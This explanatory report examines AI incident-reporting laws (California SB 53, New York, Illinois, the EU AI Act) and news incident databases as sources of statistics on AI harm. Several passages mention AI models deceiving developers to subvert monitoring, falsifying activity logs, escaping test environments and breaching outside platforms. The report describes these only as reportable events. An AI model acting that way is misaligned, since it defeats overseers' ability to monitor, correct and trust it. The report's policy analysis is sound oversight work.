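# Mandatory disclosure and incident reporting as data sources for AI monitoring

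## How legal reporting duties produce data about AI

Mandatory disclosure means that the law requires companies or public bodies to share information they would otherwise keep private. Incident reporting is a type of mandatory disclosure that applies when something goes wrong. Aviation, medicine and road transport have had such rules for decades. Lawmakers have begun to write them for artificial intelligence, in laws such as California's SB 53, which covers the developers of the largest models, and the EU AI Act, which also covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. A *reporting duty* is a legal obligation to send specified information to an authority or to publish it, and its *trigger* is the event or fact that activates it.

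Legislators wrote these duties mainly so that officials could respond to problems, but the filings also accumulate into records that could help answer questions about AI's effects on society. These include whether AI is causing more harm per mile, conversation or diagnosis, or is simply being used more; which hospitals, police forces and employers use it, and for what; how it is affecting people's work; and whether the developers of the most capable models keep those models under control.

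Developers and the organisations that use their systems hold most of the evidence. If an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through tools such as a browser or an email account) sends a customer's data to a stranger, the explanation is probably in the log of its actions and in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produced along the way. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases usually lack such material because contribution is voluntary and the contents are sensitive. Information about ordinary use is scarce too. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) report in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a 2024 index of openness at 14 major developers gave them an average of 15% for information on how people use their models and with what effects, the lowest score in any area.

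### What the news collections count

Without compulsory reports, researchers have mostly counted news stories. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Volunteers submit articles, and human editors sort them into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The editors tried to add developers' responses to the entries, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few on record.

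The other large collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. AIM is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models sort the events about AI into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and everything else. By early December 2026, AIM held about 19,500 incidents and hazards. The AIID's numbering had reached 1618 in its roundup for the end of July.

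Both collections partly measure press attention. AIM gathers coverage of an event for four days and is likely to record later articles on the same event as a new one, so it can count a long-running story several times. On its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page, the OECD calls the tool a "media discourse monitor". That description is fair, since the entries for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that advanced AI could crash the price of land and gold. Entries in the AIID also depend on what its editors are curious about. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how fake videos around an election in Kosovo prompted a search back through the local press, which produced a cluster of Kosovan entries. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

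Changes in public attention can push the number of reported incidents up or down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI grows along with its use and brings in more reports, while familiarity makes individual failures less newsworthy. Time magazine wrote that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. Across its whole collection, the OECD finds that incidents are getting more coverage but make up a smaller share of all AI news, though neither its figure nor Time's measures harm.

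California's collision reports provide a rare check on incident counts drawn from news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIID's self-driving incidents with these reports, which companies testing autonomous vehicles must send to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the department received as many as 22 reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relation, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.199. Some of the mismatch arises because the AIID also includes Teslas under human supervision and a few events outside California. Still, the AIID alone would have given very little indication of when collisions rose or fell.

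The AIID and AIM also have poor coverage of harm to workers and of failures to control AI systems. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both collections for incidents affecting workers and found only 57 in the AIID, while AIM had tagged workers as affected in 600. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news coverage favours emotive stories with measurable harm. News outlets will therefore seldom report that a model has quietly worked around its developer's restrictions if nobody was injured.

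### From event to statistic

A legal duty makes reporting the job of people who know the system and may face a penalty for staying silent, but events are still filtered at several stages before they become public data. First, someone at the company has to notice the event, or a user has to complain. Someone, quite possibly a lawyer, then judges whether it meets the legal trigger for reporting, and if it does, the company files a report. The authority checks the report for gaps and duplicates, and may then publish it in full, publish only a yearly total, or publish nothing.

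Losses along this path multiply. The numbers below are invented, and all 100 events in the first row do meet the trigger.

| Step | Share that gets through (invented) | Events left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event happens | – | 100 |
| Company notices it | 60% | 60 |
| Company judges it reportable | 50% | 30 |
| Company files | 80% | 24 |
| Authority accepts the filing | 100% | 24 |
| Authority publishes a yearly total | 100% | 24 |

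The company files 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 reports. The gap of 76 is *under-reporting*, and statisticians can sometimes estimate it if they have a second record of the same events. A constant gap would be tolerable for many purposes, but the gap changes. If the company installs better monitoring the next year and notices 80 events instead of 60, filings rise by a third, to 32, even though the number of events is the same. Similarly, a company that looks hard for its failures will appear worse than one that does not.

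Even well-equipped firms have difficulty noticing incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Other harms never take the form of an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives dependence on a chatbot as an example, because it grows slowly and rarely produces a moment that anyone could report. The paper makes this point about news and court records, but it applies equally to a law that requires reports only when an incident occurs.

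### Counts and denominators

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. That requires a rate, which is the count divided by a *denominator*, the amount of use. If a hypothetical robotaxi service had 100 collisions over one million trips in its first year and 150 over two million in its second, collisions would rise by half, but the rate would fall from 100 to 75 per million trips.

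Now suppose that only 24% of those collisions are reported to the authority each year. It receives 24 reports in the first year and 36 in the second, which gives rates of 24 and 18 per million. These rates are too low by a factor of about four, but the fall of a quarter is correct. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing periods over quoting absolute levels because a stable bias cancels out in the comparison. However, the bias can easily change between periods, as the monitoring example above shows.

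In their worked example, they estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew even though the share of harmful conversations fell from 60% to about a third.

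These figures are rough because they apply ChatGPT data to every other chatbot. They may well overstate the share of harmful responses in ordinary conversations, since OpenAI measured its models' responses on conversations it described as challenging. When the researchers ran a simulation that included their uncertainties, it gave a 58.6% weight to the interpretation that use had risen and risk per use had fallen. The estimate was possible only because OpenAI published that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. As of May 2026, Google had released no equivalent figure for Gemini.

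Incident rates are easier to calculate for autonomous vehicles, because California also requires companies testing them to report the miles they drive. When Abraham and colleagues divided the AI Incident Database's count of incidents, which was flat over time, by those miles, the rate fell, but too unevenly to rule out chance.

### Four kinds of duty, seven questions

The mileage statement and the collision report fulfill different kinds of duty, and calculating a collision rate requires both. An *incident report* follows a particular event. A *periodic report*, such as a yearly mileage statement or a listed company's annual report, is due on a set schedule, whether or not anything has happened. *Registration* puts a system or its user on a list, often before use begins, so it provides the most direct information about where AI is. *Publication* requires a company to make a document public.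 For example, the EU AI Act requires a public summary of training data for general-purpose models on the EU market. One law can impose several of these duties.

Incident reports provide little evidence about how AI affects employment. A firm that stops hiring junior staff has no incident to report, so the evidence has to come from periodic filings or layoff notices.

Seven questions bring out what a given duty is worth as a source of data:

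1. **Who must report?** A developer may never learn what happened in a hospital that uses its model. Rules for listed companies have a different hole: *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers only companies registered with the US securities regulator, leaves out OpenAI, although its authors link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.
2. **What is the trigger?** Some triggers require actual harm. Others take in a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, whereas mature high-risk industries collect them as a matter of routine.
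3. **Which fields are compulsory?** An open question about what went wrong suits an investigator. For counting causes, fixed categories such as "intentional misuse" work better.
4. **How soon?** A short deadline brings an early warning with few facts in it, and the value of the record then depends on whether anyone must correct it later.
5. **To whom?** If reports go to many authorities, possibly none of them has the total.
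6. **Who may see it?** Confidentiality can make people franker. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation safety on that principle. It also limits what outsiders can check.
7. **Is there a denominator?** If the duty does not supply one, someone has to find a measure of use that covers the same systems over the same period.

### The case made in California

The California report makes the fullest official argument for applying legal reporting duties to advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, and a group of academics published it in June 2025. Its model is *adverse-event reporting*, as used for vaccines, in which doctors, manufacturers and patients report bad outcomes to a government system after a product is in use.

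Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators cannot list in advance every way a new technology will hurt people, but that collecting reports of damaging outcomes in general can reveal harms nobody had thought to look for. They also expect that if reports circulate, companies could fix a shared weakness before it causes an expensive accident, and that a common format would help officials and firms see patterns. They argue that the burden should be modest because a company files only when something has happened and the agency mostly waits for reports.

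That last claim is the weakest, because someone has to read and investigate the filings. The report cites an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though it argues that the benefits are likely to be far larger. It also cites evidence from vaccines suggesting that many people ignore even a compulsory duty to report. It therefore predicts that reporting will work best where the person reporting also wants the problem solved, or gets some legal protection for speaking up.

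Catching unforeseen harms requires a broad reporting trigger, but a broad trigger can bury useful incident reports among trivial ones. The report therefore recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, reviewing the incidents reported, and then widening the set. This is sensible regulation, but it complicates the statistics, because each widening raises the count for reasons unrelated to safety.

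They recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, who could supply some of the events that a company fails to notice, or notices and sets aside. They also suggest that developers might earn an exemption from compulsory reporting if they did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. The exemption has some appeal as an incentive to test, but it would weaken the data, because exempt developers' incidents could drop out of the count while people went on using their models.

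Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, about three months after the report appeared. The law's incident-reporting duty initially covers only a handful of developers and a short list of grave events.

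## California's SB 53 and the matching laws in New York and Illinois

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers.

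Businesses that only use a frontier model have no duty to report incidents. If a model fails at a bank, the duty to report can apply only to the model's developer, and only if the developer finds out. Members of the public may also report incidents, but Cal OES only has to review reports from developers.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on the term *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft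 if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
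3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in circumstances that meet two further conditions.

The first three categories require actual harm. For the second, the harm probably has to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of damage on that scale, though the wording is open to argument. If a foreign government copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the first category until someone was hurt as a result.

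Legislators narrowed the incident categories late in the process. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories to events that actually result in harm. Others raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. For anyone using the reports as data, the loss of near misses probably matters more than the smaller fine, because near misses are much more common than disasters and would provide more data.

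Deception is the only category that can still cover a near miss, but only if five conditions are met. The model must use deceptive techniques, and it must use them against its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The deception must also subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and happen in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "materially increased", so the company has to judge how much closer a misbehaving model came to causing 50 deaths. Two companies could easily reach different answers about the same event.

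The invented cases below show where the line falls.

| Event (invented) | Must the developer report it under SB 53? |
| --- | --- |
| Hackers copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No, because the first category requires death or injury |
| An agent that nobody can stop wrecks $300 million of equipment, injuring no one | No, because the damage is under $1 billion |
| An agent that nobody can stop shuts off a ventilator and a patient dies | Yes, as loss of control causing death |
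| A model lies to its developer in a test built to provoke lying | No, because of the exception for evaluations |
| A model writing code inside the company falsifies its own activity log | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide and the user dies | Probably not, unless the reply counts as loss of control |

The chatbot case shows that the law covers few of AI's everyday effects. Millions of harmful conversations about suicide, of the kind estimated in the previous section, could take place without resulting in a report.

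### Deadlines and compulsory fields

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police rather than Cal OES, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the 15-day report is still due afterwards. Developers may amend a report when they learn more but are not required to, so the first version may remain the only one.

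The reporting form has to contain four fields. A completed report might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Date of the incident | March 3, 2027 |
| Why it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury |
| Short, plain statement | An agent using our model kept factory equipment running after a stop command. A worker was hurt. |
| Associated with internal use? | No |

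With a hundred such reports, a statistician could count incidents by month, separate internal use from the rest, and use the second field to sort incidents roughly into the four categories. Little else could be tabulated, because the act has no compulsory field for the number of people hurt, the model's name, the industry, the cause or the fix. A company might include all or none of these in its statement, so a missing injury count does not mean that nobody was injured.

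The form has to record the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it, which is when the 15-day reporting period starts. If a company files a report in June about an event in March, Cal OES cannot tell from the four fields alone whether the report is late or the company took three months to notice the event. Time to detection would be one of the more useful things to measure because it would help distinguish a real rise in incidents from better monitoring.

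The four fields look like a minimum, so Cal OES could probably add questions. It already runs an online portal where developers and the public can submit incident reports, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page gives no count of reports received, and as of early December 2026, Cal OES does not appear to have published one elsewhere. The act exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state's first annual summary is due in January 2027 at the earliest.

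The eventual number will probably be small, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If qualifying events happened independently at a steady average of three a year, about one year in five would have one event or none, and almost as many would have five or more. A rise from one to five could therefore be due to chance. A count of zero would also be hard to interpret, since it could reflect weak monitoring or narrow legal judgements as easily as an absence of incidents.

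### Filings that do not depend on an incident

SB 53 also creates three regular streams of information, and for most research purposes these are better than the incident reports.

The first is confidential. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing. The public documents cover only models that a company has released, but the most serious risks may emerge well before release, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Under the final version, only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

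Quarterly summaries could in principle show whether models inside the companies are getting harder to control, but the act sets no template for them. One developer could send figures on how often its models bypassed a restriction, while another could send two paragraphs concluding that the risk was low. At best, Cal OES could then follow each company over time, but it would have no sound way to combine the summaries across companies.

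The second stream consists of *frontier AI frameworks*, public documents in which large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. A framework has to cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators and its plans for responding to incidents. Each company writes its own rules, but the law requires it to follow them. A large developer has to review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Over several years this should produce a record of when each company tightened or loosened its rules.

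The third is a *transparency report* for each new or substantially modified model, which the developer has to publish by the time of release. All frontier developers have to give seven items:

- the company's website
- a way for people to contact the company
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- general restrictions on its use

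Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework. They can meet this requirement by including the information in the *system card* that companies already publish with a new model to describe its abilities and test results.

Researchers could use these reports to track how many frontier models are released each year and what share of them outsiders tested. The data would have gaps, since companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 also doesn't require any filing to state how many people use a model or how many hours its agents run, so incident rates can't be calculated without other data.

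### How outsiders use the published documents

Outsiders can already use the frameworks and system cards to check whether companies keep their own commitments. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026 and again in September.

The February complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The framework called for extra safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behaviour in models with that rating. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only when a model combined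 high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it said this model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, backed by its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The dispute arose from published documents, but settling it would require evidence from OpenAI's internal tests. The state Attorney General's office, the only body that can sue for the fines, told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

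By September, the relevant document was the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet the law's requirement. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and to give the model a tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not assess loss of control, as the Midas Project pointed out.

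OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. That does not really explain why the tiers are missing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results. If OpenAI had assigned tiers, they would probably appear in the system cards, and if it had not, it seems to have departed from its framework. A court might still accept the Preparedness evaluations as an adequate substitute.

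The September complaint was much easier to check than the February one because OpenAI had promised something specific that anybody could look for. Complaint counts are therefore a poor way to rank companies. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan and Forlini that companies choose their own rules. A company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would be very hard to catch breaking its promise.

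### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted versions of SB 53. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Both laws use California's computing and revenue thresholds and define a critical safety incident in the same words, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* shows for Illinois. The four report fields are also the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

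The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, recipients and supporting duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws on many of these points.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Frontier developers must; the public may | Frontier developers must; the public may | Frontier developers must; the public may |
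| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Developers register with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
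| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

When a reporting deadline starts running may matter as much as how long it is. In California, it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company could argue that it had discovered only an odd event and needed several weeks to work out whether all the conditions on deception were met. New York's law makes this argument harder. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois also uses a reasonable-belief test, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety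 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

New York and Illinois should therefore receive reports earlier, probably including some about events that turn out not to qualify. Cal OES may receive fewer but more detailed reports. Because amendments are optional in both California and New York, California's later reports could easily be the better record. A difference between the two states' totals would not necessarily mean that anyone had concealed incidents.

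The Illinois audit may be the most valuable addition for researchers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary and must describe any material deviation. Compliance includes reporting incidents, so an auditor could find incidents that a developer failed to report. No other part of these three laws provides a regular outside check on under-reporting. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

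The Illinois law also requires large developers to publish their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which would spare researchers from copying facts out of long PDF files. These developers must also file an annual statement of who they are and who owns them, so Illinois will have a list of the large companies it covers. Without that list, nobody can be sure whether a company that never reports has had no incidents or falls below the thresholds.

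John Bailey compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Crowell & Moring go further and describe the laws as essentially a national framework. The laws' shared definitions bring them close to one, but none of the three state offices will automatically hold all the reports.

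### What a federal rule would do to the state's data

SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require any report to California, so a designation could remove the state from the reporting system altogether.

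Once Cal OES has designated a federal standard, a developer may opt in by declaring to Cal OES that it intends to use it. The developer then counts as complying with the state's incident rules as long as it meets the federal standard, and violates the California act if it doesn't. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become binding on any developer that opted in.

Letting each developer choose where to report is a problem for the state's data. Suppose six developers each file two reports a year with Cal OES, and four of them then switch to a federal system. California's count would fall from 12 to 4 even if AI caused harm just as often as before. The act requires neither the federal government nor the developers that switch to send Cal OES copies of the federal reports. Cal OES would therefore need federal officials' cooperation to compile even a simple yearly total, and the published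 trend would be misleading unless Cal OES said which companies had switched.

The clause appears to cover only incident reports, because it refers to compliance with the section of the act that deals with them. The duties to send quarterly summaries and to publish frameworks and transparency reports are in a different section, so they should continue after a switch.

Illinois has a similar clause. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI safety in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new models. The firm adds that a later federal framework with incident reporting could qualify as a substitute. One national reporting system could well be better than three state ones, since it would avoid duplicates and might require more detail. The benefit to researchers would depend on what federal officials chose to publish.

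### Proposals to expand reporting

California's own officials and advisers now want more information than SB 53 produces. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a think-tank study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how the state should put the law into practice. It describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which rules may be badly designed if they are made early and may come after the damage if they are made late. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies tell them.

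The study leaves several basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Sorting would take substantial work if the number of reports grew, and Singer and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. They also conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their advice has a fair chance of reaching the officials in charge because one author now works at Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group behind the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic, which must file under the law.

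Governor Newsom had already ordered state agencies on September 18, 2026, to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which came out on November 18, include state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers and expanded reporting of safety incidents. California's Government Operations Agency prepared them after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES. OpenAI, whose models breached the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July, has also asked for changes to SB 53.

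*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53 did not require anyone to report such an escape unless it injured someone, caused damage on a catastrophic scale or met all five conditions on deception. The state is therefore arguing for a broader reporting duty based on incidents that the current duty may largely not have covered.

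These are still recommendations, and the four categories stand until the Legislature changes them. The group of companies covered could also change, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Assembly committee's analysis gives a good reason to update them, which is that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power than the current threshold. For now, the act only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold.

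If the Legislature widens the trigger, the count will probably jump, possibly within a year or two of the first published figure. Cal OES could make the counts before and after the change easier to compare by requiring each report to state the incident's legal category and the model's training compute. It could then keep publishing a count under the 2026 definitions alongside the new one.

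## The EU AI Act's two serious-incident duties

The EU AI Act covers a much broader range of incidents than the American state laws. These can include a death that follows from an ordinary software error, pollution of a river, or discrimination against job applicants, most of which SB 53 leaves out. The Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to *high-risk AI systems*, meaning those in uses or products that the Act lists for strict rules, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 55 applies to *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2026, only Article 55 is likely to produce compulsory reports.

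Both duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Providers outside Europe have the same duties if they sell in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### What counts as a serious incident

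Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction becomes a *serious incident* if an AI system's part in it results, even indirectly, in one of four kinds of harm:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
3. an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
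4. serious harm to property or the environment

Industry has broadly criticized the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). The most detailed official interpretation so far is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which was written for high-risk systems and is not final.

The Act never defines "incident". The Commission treats a malfunction as any failure to work as intended or to perform as well as the provider claims in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Most software does these things from time to time, so in practice what a provider has to report depends on the harm caused.

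Under the Commission's proposed test, a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. This applies even if a human decision came in between. If software misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient suffers, the software is an indirect cause. The draft excludes harm that results from a user's own unexpected errors, but not harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Providers will have some room to argue about which of these happened.

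Serious harm to health can involve just one person, and includes a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and a psychological disease that keeps someone from significant activities. Property damage should make the property unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price, so a single wrecked machine might qualify. This threshold is also low compared with California's SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk requires more than $1 billion in damage. For environmental harm, the Commission draws on other EU laws and considers how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is.

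The infrastructure category covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. A day-long power cut across a city would probably not qualify, but it might if it destroyed specialised equipment that the operator could not readily replace or records that nobody could restore. If a provider cannot yet tell whether the disruption is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report.

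The three American laws have no counterpart to the Act's fundamental-rights category. It is the only category in Article 3(49) without the word "serious", so read literally, it would require a provider to report a single applicant's unlawful rejection. The Commission rejects that reading and would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds.

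The draft gives no number for "large scale", and this gap could affect the size of the eventual dataset more than any other. The draft also uses one person's wrongly refused loan to illustrate indirect harm, which is hard to reconcile with the large-scale test, so two lenders with the same fault could reasonably reach different conclusions about whether to report it.

Under-reporting is also likely to be worse for rights infringements than for deaths. A provider can report a death without conceding wrongdoing, but reporting an infringement comes close to admitting that someone has broken discrimination law. And a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection, so there may be no complaint to start an inquiry.

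### Who reports on high-risk systems, and when

Under Article 73, the provider reports to the *market surveillance authority* (the national body that supervises the relevant products) in the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where it occurred, under the Commission's draft it reports to the authority in the member state where the deployer has its place of business.

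A deployer, such as an employer or hospital, that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations; SB 53 has no such rule.

The deadlines depend on the harm, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a reproduction of the legal text.

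| Event | Latest date for a report |
| --- | --- |
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

A *widespread infringement* is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states, for example when one operator commits the same breach in at least three of them at once. According to the draft guidance, it triggers a report only if it is also a serious incident.

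These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The wording still leaves room for delay. The reporting period starts when the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the "serious incident", and harm counts as a serious incident only if an AI system led to it. A provider that knew about an injury in March could argue that the period began in May, when it learned that its system was responsible.

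The provider may file an incomplete first report but must follow it with a complete one. That should make the European record better than California's, where amendments are optional. The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later finding about the causes. The draft guidance gives software updates and changes to log files as examples.

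The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. The Commission could therefore compile an EU-wide total, which no office can do automatically for the three American states. The Commission would first have to remove duplicates, since a provider whose system fails in four countries may file in all four.

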